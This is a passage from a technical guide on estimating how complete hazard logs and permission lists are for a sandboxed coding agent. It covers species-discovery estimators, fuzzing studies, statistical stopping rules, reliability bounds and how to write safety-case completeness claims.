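A missing mass of 3% could come from six missing kinds or from 600 much rarer ones, so it does not mean that 3% of the kinds are missing. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao argued that a single best estimate of the total is unreasonable because any number of kinds can share the missing probability. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains that she proposed a lower bound instead.

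Her bound, Chao1, uses the number of kinds seen once (f₁) and seen twice (f₂):

total ≥ known kinds + f₁² ÷ 2f₂

For the operator this is 25 + 36 ÷ 6 = 31, so at least six kinds are missing. (The full formula multiplies the second term by (n − 1)/n, which is 0.995 here.)

The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra. The expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are all sums over the same unknown probabilities, so in a long record the square of the number seen once is at most twice the product of the other two. Rearranging gives f₁² ÷ 2f₂ as the minimum number of unseen kinds. The bound is exact if all kinds are equally common and too low if some are much rarer than others.

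The estimate is a lower bound on average, so a single record can give a figure that is too high. If the operator had happened to see only one kind twice, the formula would have given 43.

The missing mass gives the operator a good idea of how often default deny will stop the agent because of a request nobody anticipated. The count gives some idea of how much analysis remains.

### Software testing as species discovery

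Böhme applied these estimates to fuzzing, a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer generates a huge number of inputs and checks whether any of them causes an error. He treats each input as an animal and each path through the tested program as a species. In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL spent a week testing a library that reads image files:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
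|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Expected wait for the next new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

Böhme found that the time since the last discovery often changes several times a minute, by a factor of up to 10,000. A tester who relied on it might have stopped at 12 hours and continued at 24, when they should have done the opposite. The Good-Turing estimate is far steadier because it uses the whole record.

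Although AFL found no crashes all week, Böhme argues that the estimate still bounds the risk. A path that crashes the program would be a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals a crash is at most the chance that it takes a new path. But the bound covers only errors that the testing tools can detect and inputs that the fuzzer can produce. No amount of fuzzing will reveal an error that needs a larger file than the fuzzer ever makes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) further limits the claim to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's, so it does not cover an agent that searches more skilfully.

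The estimated number of paths was less reliable than the probability. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. At 24 hours, the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore almost 1,000 above the final estimate, and the 24-hour estimate was almost 200 below the number of paths AFL eventually found.

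### The assumptions and their biases

These estimates assume a fixed population, independent observations, a stable demand profile and reliable sorting into kinds. When an assumption fails, the direction of the error is often predictable:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed population | An update adds new kinds after the data were collected | Too low |
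| | Designers remove some hazards between the two teams' searches | Too high for the current system |
| Independent observations | Both teams use the same checklist | Count too low |
| | The teams divide the system between them | Count too high |
| | The agent retries each failed request several times | Missing mass too low |
| | One task brings in several new kinds at once | Missing mass too high |
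| Stable demand profile | The agent gets unfamiliar work | Usually too low |
| | The record contains stranger tasks than daily use does | Usually too high |
| Reliable sorting | Analysts put two different hazards under one name | Too low |
| | Analysts give one hazard two names | Too high |

Overestimating the number of missing entries wastes time, but underestimating it can lead someone to sign off a list that is far from complete.

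Retries can lower the number of request kinds recorded as seen once. If the agent needs a new kind of request for only one task, but the request fails and is repeated four times, the record shows that kind as seen five times. The operator can avoid this by counting the tasks that needed each kind, instead of the requests.

Counting by task creates the opposite problem. Suppose the operator records 200 tasks and finds six kinds of access that each occur in only one task, but four of those kinds come from a single database move. Dividing 6 by 200 gives 3%, the expected number of new kinds per task. The probability that the next task needs anything new is lower. To estimate it, the operator divides the number of tasks that contain at least one of the six kinds by 200. There are at most three such tasks, so the estimate is at most 1.5%.

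Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested this correction on fuzzing, where one unusual input can reach a thousand new pieces of code. The ordinary formula can then give a "probability" greater than one. In one test, they ran an unguided fuzzer, whose way of choosing inputs doesn't change, on the SQLite database. The chance of reaching new code fell to one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes on average. The corrected estimate fell to that level after 7.2 minutes, but the ordinary one took almost six hours.

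The biggest difficulty for permission lists and hazard logs may be deciding what counts as a kind. If the operator sorts the agent's 300 downloads by server and they all come from one server, the missing mass is zero. If the operator sorts them by library and 15 libraries appear only once, the missing mass is 5%. The first figure is correct for a list of servers and the second for a list of libraries. Both ways of sorting can fail to reveal a missing prohibition. For example, if the agent looks up a host name it should not, and the operator sorts the request under the existing kind "name resolution", the record contains no new kind.

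Hazard descriptions are even vaguer. If the second auditor had matched 30 of the contractors' hazards instead of 35, the estimated number missing would have risen from about one to nearly four, even though the systems were the same.

### False peaks

Liyanage and colleagues tested seven related estimators, including Chao's method and the jackknife, on how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. For five small programs, they could find the true answer by running the fuzzer until it reached nothing new. The estimates for these programs eventually became accurate, and the jackknife did best.

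On six larger programs, the estimators repeatedly produced what the researchers call false peaks, which are predicted maximums that the fuzzer later exceeds. For a program that reads data files, the fuzzer had covered 1,095 blocks of code after three hours, and all seven estimators gave 1,095 as the most it could ever cover. It had covered 1,113 blocks after a day and 1,124 after a week, and both times all seven gave the current count as the maximum. Agreement between the estimators is weak evidence that they are right, because they all rely on the same counts of rare finds.

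A discovery curve can also look flat while new entries are still arriving. In week-long tests of 32 programs, Liyanage and colleagues found a convincing levelling-off in only one. For most of the others, coverage grew with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in time added about the same amount. Suppose a permission list gains ten entries between the first and tenth minutes, ten more by minute 100, and ten more by minute 1,000. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks flat by then, although another ten entries will arrive by minute 10,000. Some of the lists that Jamrozik and Wan mined may have levelled off only in this sense.

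The researchers then checked whether the estimators failed because the fuzzer learned from its discoveries. They built an artificial version of each large program's record in which the chance of reaching each block never changed and the true total was known. The estimates still showed false peaks. They carried almost no information about the total until the search had used about a tenth of the effort needed to finish, after which they came within 3% of it. An operator can't tell from the estimate whether a search has reached that point.

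### When the search adapts

When an input reaches new code, most modern fuzzers keep it and make variations on it, which often reach more new code nearby. The probability of finding a given error therefore rises during the test. This violates the assumption of a stable profile and creates what Böhme calls adaptive bias.

Two things push the Good-Turing estimate down. It averages over the whole test, including the early part when the fuzzer had few useful inputs to vary. The fuzzer also concentrates on the area around each new path and soon takes that path again, so the path no longer counts as seen only once. A team of analysts does something similar if it finds a hazard in one service and then examines that service closely.

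In 2018 Böhme thought the problem was manageable because he expected the bias to shrink as discoveries slowed, and a preliminary study of six programs supported him. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level may need a test that is orders of magnitude longer.

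They proposed two new kinds of estimator, and Lee and Böhme later tested one of each on eight programs. The first, Reset, counts as rare only what has occurred once since the fuzzer last kept a new input. Its estimates were at least a hundred times too low for every program. The second makes a separate estimate for each input that the fuzzer varies and then combines them. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, which Lee and Böhme reduced to about 33 times. Even the best of these estimators would therefore put a true risk of one in 10,000 at roughly one in 300, though this error is on the safe side.

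One proposed solution is to wait until the number of kinds seen once falls to the number seen twice. Its proponents argue that by then adaptation has little effect and the number still missing is no greater than the number seen once. The operator, with six kinds seen once and three seen twice, has not reached this point. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the idea by comparing adaptive fuzzers with random ones and using artificial programs whose true totals are known. It notes that the bias might shrink, level off or grow again during a test.

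There is reason for caution because the proof behind the rule covers only populations in which every kind is equally likely. If a system has 25 common kinds and a thousand rare ones that each occur once in a billion requests, the common kinds will soon all have appeared many times. The number of kinds seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice will then probably both be zero, even though the thousand rare kinds are still missing.

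### Rare kinds and severe ones

None of these estimates accounts for how much harm a missing entry could do. Suppose the operator keeps recording until the missing mass is one in 10,000. If the agent makes 1,000 requests a day, a new kind will turn up about every ten days at first. If one in a hundred of those causes a catastrophe, the operator can expect one roughly every three years at that rate.

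The worst kinds of request are also likely to be among the unseen ones. If a kind of request destroyed a database every week, somebody would already have noticed and stopped it. The harmful kinds that remain are more likely to be rare, and a method based on frequencies is of little use for a kind that occurs once in several years.

The operator can make a separate estimate for severe kinds. If one of the six kinds seen only once could have caused serious harm, the estimated probability that the next request is of a new and severe kind is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. But an estimate based on a single event is very uncertain, and if none of the six had been severe, the formula would have given an implausible zero. The estimate also requires people to agree on which kinds are severe, and the two contractors sometimes disagreed.

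A limit on the damage is more useful. If no request can cause a loss of more than 10,000 hours of work, a missing mass of 3% means that unseen kinds cause an average loss of at most 0.03 × 10,000 = 300 hours per request. That bound is far too high to be reassuring. If tested backups and a restricted account keep the worst loss to ten hours, the bound falls to 0.3 hours. To get the same improvement by observation alone, the operator would have to reduce the missing mass to about one in 30,000, and establishing that would take far more than 200 requests.

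## Deciding when to stop searching

To decide when to end a search, teams need a stopping rule, which is a criterion fixed in advance for ending a search or test. An estimate of what is missing is not enough by itself. Teams use several stopping rules, which support very different claims.

### What each rule lets a team claim

Many searches end because the budget has run out. The team can then claim only that it did the work it planned. The one merit of this rule is that it prevents anyone from choosing to stop when the results look good.

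Other teams stop after a period with no new hazards. Suppose new hazards turn up at random, at an average rate of r a week. The chance of finding none in four weeks is e^(−4r), which is 5% when r is about 0.75. Four weeks without a new hazard therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a week, or 39 a year. This weak bound applies only to the kind of search the team was doing.

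A team can also stop when it estimates that few defects remain. *Buying Software with Exact Confidence* (1990), from Bell Labs, gives software buyers such a rule. The buyer picks a number m and a probability, then tests until at most m defects remain with that probability. The calculation assumes that the time to find each defect is an independent draw from one known distribution. The paper argues that buyers typically know this distribution because they test all the time.

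Few people who keep hazard logs know how long each hazard takes to find on average. Suppose a sandbox has 20 hazards that each take a month to find on average and 20 that each take ten months. After three months, the team has found about 19 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones, so about 16 are still missing. If the team believes that every hazard takes a month on average, it will conclude that only about one is missing.

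The remaining option is to stop when the evidence puts a low enough upper bound on the probability of failure. This bound is closer to what the person signing wants to know, although it doesn't measure how many entries the list lacks.

| Stop when | Claim it supports | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The budget is spent | The team did the planned work | Nothing else |
| A set period passes with no new finds | This search now finds new entries at less than a certain rate | The search and the system stayed the same |
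| Few defects remain, by estimate | At most m defects remain, with a stated probability | The team knows how long defects take to find |
| A bound on failure probability is low enough | The system fails on less than a stated share of demands | The tests resemble real use, and testers notice every failure |

A project can combine these approaches. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, tied the stopping rules for Space Shuttle flight software to both a reliability prediction and a risk analysis.

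### Testing without a failure

The bound on failure probability has the simplest mathematics. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job. For the sandbox, a demand could be one task, and a failure could be a task in which the agent reaches a host that isn't on the permission list. Let p be the probability of failure on each demand. If demands are independent, the chance of n clean demands in a row is

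(1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose that p is really 0.001 or worse. The chance of a clean run is then at most 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, the operator needs a run so long that such a bad system would get through it at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The operator therefore needs 2,995 clean demands for 95% confidence, or 4,603 for 99%. As a rule of thumb, n clean demands give a bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many demands.

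Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case where this was practical. A utility company offered to show a regulator that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. It had a simulator that everyone agreed produced realistic demands, and a way to judge correctly whether the software had handled each one. The plan was to run 5,000 demands.

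Most operators have neither advantage. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, explain that test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in actual use. Suppose 46 of the operator's 4,603 clean tasks were database moves and the rest were bug fixes. If database moves later make up 20% of the work, the old bound no longer applies. The 46 clean database moves show only that such moves fail less than 9.5% of the time, at 99% confidence. The overall failure probability could be as high as 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.019, or 19 times the original claim. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate a bound when the test profile differs from the real one.

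An unnoticed failure counts as a clean task. If the operator's monitoring catches only half the failures, 4,603 apparently clean tasks support a bound of 0.002 on the failure probability per task, instead of 0.001. If the monitoring doesn't cover name lookups, those tasks support no bound on name-lookup failures.

### After a failure and a repair

If the agent reaches an unapproved host on task 1,000 and the operator finds and repairs the cause, the operator cannot resume the count and run only the remaining 3,603 tasks. The earlier tasks ran on a sandbox with a different configuration, and the failure-free rule allows no failures.

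The repair may also have made things worse. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using a record of past improvement as evidence about safety-critical software. There is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and the only good way he sees to rule one out is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

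The regulator in the nuclear case proposed to treat the repaired software as a new system and repeat the whole test. Littlewood and Wright show that this rule can be too lenient, because restarting the count discards the evidence against the system that an early failure provides. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test. If its owner may retake the test as often as necessary, the system has an even chance of passing within 69 attempts without any improvement.

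They propose a Bayesian rule instead. The tester starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r failures in n demands, the probability density of p is proportional to

pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

The test continues until 99% of this distribution lies below 0.001. With no failures, that takes 4,602 demands, one fewer than the classical calculation. Each failure raises the total:

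| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 | Total demands for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

To find how many more clean demands are needed, the operator subtracts those already run from the required total. Under the rule in the middle column, the operator needs 5,635 more after a failure on task 1,000, 6,634 more after a failure on the first task, and 2,033 more after a failure on the last, task 4,602. If the sandbox fails on task 1,000 and again 2,500 tasks later, the operator needs another 8,402 − 3,500 = 4,902.

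Littlewood and Wright were unhappy that a late failure could make the next test easier than the original. They also thought the target was the wrong one. Someone who is 99% sure that p is below 0.001 has said nothing about how bad p might be in the other 1% of cases. They preferred to ask how likely the system is to survive a given number of future demands. After N clean demands, the chance of surviving the next n₀ is

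(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1 + n₀)

With N = 4,602 and n₀ = 46, this is 99%. The right-hand column gives the totals for that target once failures occur. At this target, the next test is always longer than the original one. Even if the failure comes on task 4,602, the operator needs 4,627 more tasks, and if it comes on task 1,000, the operator needs 8,229 more. Even when nothing has failed, after 1,000 clean tasks there is only about a one in two chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean.

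Both columns use Littlewood and Wright's conservative assumption that p is the same after a repair as before it, because nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed. But Littlewood and Wright concede that their model is not conservative enough, since it also assumes that a repair never makes p worse. This matters for a permission list because an operator who repairs a failed build by adding a second package server has opened a new route, and the 5,635 tasks include no extra allowance for it.

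The order of testing matters too. The reactor's testers found it convenient to run demands in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together. Anyone who does this has to finish every batch before applying the rule, because the first failure they find might not have come first in a random order.

### A bound from the number of faults

The rules so far depend only on whether the system fails. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* derives a bound from the number of faults in the system and gives credit for repairs.

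Consider one fault that would cause λ failures per hour on average. The chance that it stays hidden for t hours is e^(−λt). If it shows itself, someone removes it, and it causes no more failures. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is therefore

λe^(−λt)

This is small if λ is large, because the fault has probably gone by then. It is also small if λ is small, because the fault hardly ever causes trouble. The worst case lies in between. To find it, differentiate with respect to λ and set the result to zero:

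e^(−λt)(1 − λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t

The worst fault is one that causes a failure about once in the time already spent. Substituting λ = 1/t gives a contribution of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No single fault can contribute more, so a system that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

N/(et)

With 10 faults and 1,000 hours, the bound is 10 ÷ 2,718, or about 0.0037 failures an hour. That is one failure every 272 hours. To see how the maximum works, compare three possible faults after 1,000 hours:

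| Failures per hour while the fault remains | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.00037 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 |

The bound is useful because the team can calculate it before testing starts, without knowing how often any fault causes a failure. But it limits only the average, so an unlucky system can do worse. It also assumes that someone detects and repairs every fault the first time it causes a failure, that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that the demand profile stays the same.

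Bishop and Bloomfield argue that breaking these assumptions matters less in the long run, and the formula shows how long that can take. Suppose a repair at hour 900 introduces one new fault. By hour 1,000, this fault has had only 100 hours to cause a failure, so it can contribute up to 1/(100e), or 0.0037, as much as all ten original faults combined. If a fault has to cause three failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound triples. If the agent starts a new kind of work at hour 1,000, the hours for faults that only this work can trigger are counted from zero.

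They checked the bound against several data sets. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required, and the worst exception came from a fault that a correction had introduced. A telephone switch sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound. For the industrial systems, however, they set N at about one and a half times the number of faults already found, so those comparisons relied on hindsight. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later obtained a less pessimistic bound, but it depends on an assumption about how failure rates vary between faults.

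Someone who signs a list needs N in advance, and the bound holds only if N is an overestimate. The Chao1 figure of at least six missing kinds is a lower bound, so it cannot be used here.

### Rates that no test can reach

All these bounds fall too slowly to be practical for the most critical systems. Regulators often want aircraft controls to fail less than once in a billion hours. Under the failure-free rule, showing this at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years. The N/(et) bound with ten faults takes about 420,000 years.

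Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, then looked for a way around it. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years, but nobody can afford 10,000 copies of a flight-control system.

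They then asked whether a team could extrapolate from its progress in removing bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as its testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

Redundancy does not help either. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only if at least two of them fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. To check that three particular versions are independent enough, a team would have to wait for failures so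 rare that testing might take over 1,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems they don't count as real-time. If a system gets one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected test time drops to about 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He adds that a project that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The sandbox operator can test for a failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks, but not one in a billion, because each coding task takes minutes of computing time.

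As Littlewood notes, some systems have shown very high reliability in service. It is hard to show that a system is this reliable before it enters service.

### When most of the danger is rare

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on how often individual software faults cause trouble. He sorted the faults in nine large products into eight classes by frequency, and Littlewood reprints the results. About a third of the faults were in the least frequent class, where each fault causes trouble about once in 5,000 years of use. Each fault in the most frequent class causes trouble about every 19 months.

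Combining these rates with the number of faults in each class gives each class's share of the failures. In the first product, the two classes with the highest failure rates contain 1.9% of the faults but cause about two-thirds of the failures. The two with the lowest rates contain 63% of the faults and cause 2.4% of the failures. Testing this product will therefore soon eliminate most of the failures but leave most of the faults in place.

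Progress slows as testing continues, because the remaining faults are harder to find and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood gives figures for a command and control system. Its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. The estimate had increased less than fourfold after almost 12 times as much testing.

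IBM's rare faults were at least a small part of the total risk. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks what happens if they are most of it. Koopman (2018) imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and drives both for a billion miles:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
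| Share of kinds seen in testing | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after every repair | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

Both cars meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, and both teams fix everything they see. Car A ends up far safer, but car B improves by only about 1%. Koopman calls car B's surprises heavy-tailed, meaning that each kind is very rare but there are so many kinds that together they account for most of the risk.

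The operator can at least tell the two cases apart, because car A meets each kind of surprise about ten times, whereas car B meets almost every kind only once. A Good-Turing estimate would be close to zero for car A and close to 100% for car B. The N/(et) bound also distinguishes them, at one surprise per 27 million miles for car A and one per 27,000 miles for car B. The bound for car B is useless because the car already does better than that.

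Koopman's figures are illustrative, and his slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. In the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and now realise they cannot catch every case. He adds that retraining a machine-learning system on a known problem may not fix it, so the calculation's assumption that repairs work is also doubtful. For him, the question is whether a company has caught enough cases to live with the rest.

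He proposes that the car recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask a person for help, though he considers this problem far from solved. A default-deny sandbox achieves part of this with little effort, because it blocks even the rarest request for an unlisted host. But the heavy-tail argument still applies fully to harmful uses of listed services.

### What earlier evidence can add

If testing can't reach the target, a team may want credit for what it already knows, such as how carefully the system was built. The Bayesian calculation can easily include this knowledge. The operator could replace the uniform starting distribution with one equivalent to having seen 2,000 clean tasks, which would shrink the test from 4,602 tasks to 2,602. But the 2,000 is hard to justify. Littlewood found no evidence that good development practice is sufficient for extreme reliability. Even good data on a development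 process would describe the average system it produces, and this system may be worse.

A good record for similar systems has the same problem. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the System Safety mailing list about aircraft certification, points out that it is hard to know whether a new type of aircraft will have the usual low accident rate or be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

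An expert's opinion is worth less than it sounds if the expert is vague about the worst case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important and look for ways to use it conservatively. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that p is below 0.0001 and says nothing about the other 1%. In that 1%, the system might fail every time. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be

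0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

This worst case is about 100 times the figure the expert had in mind. A short test greatly reduces it, because a very bad system would almost certainly fail the test. After 100 clean demands, the worst case falls to about 0.00014, by the same kind of maximisation as in the N/(et) bound. Starting from the uniform distribution, the operator would need about 7,300 clean demands to reach the same figure. This reduction in testing depends on the expert's 99% confidence being justified. If the right figure was 90%, the worst case after 100 clean demands is about 0.0005.

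Evidence that a system has no faults at all is more powerful. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* considers programs that probably contain no defects. If a program has a 99% chance of being free of defects, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it runs. This avoids Butler and Finelli's difficulty, but the 99% has to come from elsewhere, usually from a proof. Proofs can contain errors, and the program's specification can be wrong.

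Littlewood uses the idea for a system with a complex primary part and a simple backup. Suppose the primary fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect. He assumes the worst, that an imperfect backup always fails when the primary does. If the backup's imperfection is independent of the primary's failures, both fail on at most one demand in a million:

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

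An operator could try this with the package server as the primary and a very simple firewall rule as the backup. But if both take their settings from the same template, a single mistake can make the primary fail and the backup imperfect, so the two probabilities can no longer be multiplied.

### Fixing the rule before the results are in

An operator who chooses the stopping rule after seeing the results can make almost any system pass. A sandbox that fails on one task in 500 has only a 13.5% chance of getting through a planned test of 1,000 tasks without a failure. But if the operator keeps testing until the sandbox completes 1,000 tasks in a row without failing, this will take about 3,200 tasks on average. The operator can then truthfully report "no failures in the last 1,000 tasks", even though the sandbox still fails on one task in 500.

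An operator can also turn a failed test into a pass by lowering the confidence level afterwards. Suppose the operator is aiming for 99% and the sandbox fails on task 3,000. If the operator now decides that 95% was enough, the test had already passed at task 2,995. Or the operator could decide that the failure doesn't count because the host was harmless or the task was unusual. Hazard logs have the same weakness, since a team that wants a month with no new hazards can record a new one as another case of an old one.

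A Bayesian might object that it doesn't matter when the operator stops, because the result of Littlewood and Wright's calculation depends only on the number of demands and failures. This is correct, and the operator may look at the count at any time, provided that every demand and failure stays in it and the starting distribution and target don't change. The sandbox with the lucky run of 1,000 would still have its earlier failures on record, and each one would have raised the required total. The process may never end, which is reasonable if the system is never good enough.

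The operator should therefore write down, before the first task, what counts as a demand and a failure, who decides doubtful cases, how the tasks are chosen, and what bound and confidence are required. Littlewood and Wright's totals can be calculated without test results, so the same document can state that one failure raises the total from 4,602 tasks to 6,635. There is little published help with these details. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Littlewood and Ladkin (2015) found a lack of practical guidance on evaluating critical software statistically.

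## Stating the completeness claim and revising it after surprises

The sandbox's safety case includes the operator's written stopping rule. The operator also has to explain in the case what the hazard log and permission list cover, the reasons to believe they are complete enough, and what would show that they are not.

A safety case can leave out major hazards. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) cites Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 accident to an RAF Nimrod in Afghanistan, which found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

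Hawkins recommends keeping the risk argument separate from the confidence argument. The risk argument shows how the operator controls each hazard on the log. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument, including reasons to think the log is complete. Mixing the two tends to produce a long, rambling case in which readers lose track of the risks.

### A weak claim and a strong one

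A weak completeness claim for the sandbox might read: "Experienced staff used recognised methods to identify the hazards, an independent reviewer checked the log, and nobody has found a new hazard for a month."

All of this could be true of a team whose diagram omits the shared disk. Hawkins's own example, a confidence argument for an insulin pump's hazard log, has much the same weakness. It has five parts: the identification process is rigorous, it is clearly defined, people follow it, they have enough experience, and somebody reviews the log thoroughly. All five concern how people worked, and none shows how much they missed.

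Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a similar gap in software standards. A rigorous process gives good reason to trust its outputs, such as test results, but a developer still has to argue that those outputs show the product is safe.

A strong claim gives the reviewer something to check at each point:

| Part of the claim | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | One coding agent, in the configuration of 1 September, fixing bugs and updating libraries. Database moves are out of scope. The harms considered are data reaching an unapproved host and damage to software that other teams use. |
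| Model | The agent, the three services, and all the storage, network connections and user accounts in the machine's own record. |
| Derivation | A shared resource matrix with 120 cells, and a HAZOP of the six flows between the agent and the services (42 questions). The team gave a reason for everything it dismissed. |
| Search effort | Two teams, 40 hours each. Nobody on the second team had helped to design the sandbox, and it found one hazard that the first team had missed. |
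| Estimate of what is missing | About 1% of tasks will need access that is not on the permission list, because ten of 1,000 recorded tasks needed something that no other task did. There is no estimate for hazards outside the model. |
| Stopping rule | No traffic to an unapproved host in 4,603 tasks, a rule written down before the first task. This puts the failure rate below one in 1,000 tasks, with 99% confidence. |
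| Limits on harm | Default deny refuses unlisted destinations. A restricted account and nightly backups limit any loss of work to ten hours. Nothing limits the harm from leaked data. |

The strong version of the completeness claim includes more admissions of ignorance than the weak one, but it is stronger because someone can prove it wrong without waiting for an accident. For example, they could find a network connection that isn't in the model, or count how many tasks need unlisted access.

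Teams that follow the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS procedure will already have some of this information, because the procedure includes recording the input documents, the techniques used, the people consulted and the hazards found. The operator has to add the estimate of what is missing, the stopping rule and the limits on harm.

### Removing doubts one at a time

The strong claim may still be wrong. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose building confidence by finding and eliminating defeaters, an idea they trace to Francis Bacon.

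They distinguish three kinds, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater contradicts the conclusion (Tweety is a penguin). An undermining defeater attacks the evidence (Tweety is really a bat). An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but shows that the conclusion may not follow from it (Tweety is too young to fly). For the sandbox, they might be:

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
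|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Someone finds a route to an unapproved host |
| Undermining | The evidence | The machine's record dates from before its last upgrade |
| Undercutting | The inference | The operator controls every hazard on the log, but the log leaves some out |

Any safety case based on a list faces the undercutting defeater that the list may be incomplete. In an example from Goodenough and colleagues, a safety case is meant to show that a medical device prevents keypad mistakes because its designers have dealt with each of three design errors. The example then adds the doubt that there may be other relevant design errors the case doesn't identify. Readers can see that this doubt is open, which is hard to see in a case that contains only supporting evidence.

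They write the result as i|n, read "i out of n", where i is the number of doubts eliminated and n the number identified. The claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous scores 4|6. The logs contain no user errors, but nobody has ruled out that the test users, or the conditions in which they used the device, were atypical. On this view a successful test matters only if it removes a doubt, so another thousand clean bug fixes would not remove a doubt about database moves.

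In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) traces the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it to rank scientific hypotheses. Cohen's example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch trained bees to find sugar on blue card, then varied other things that might explain how they found it, such as shape and smell. A hypothesis moves up a rank when it survives a new kind of variation, but not when it passes an old test again.

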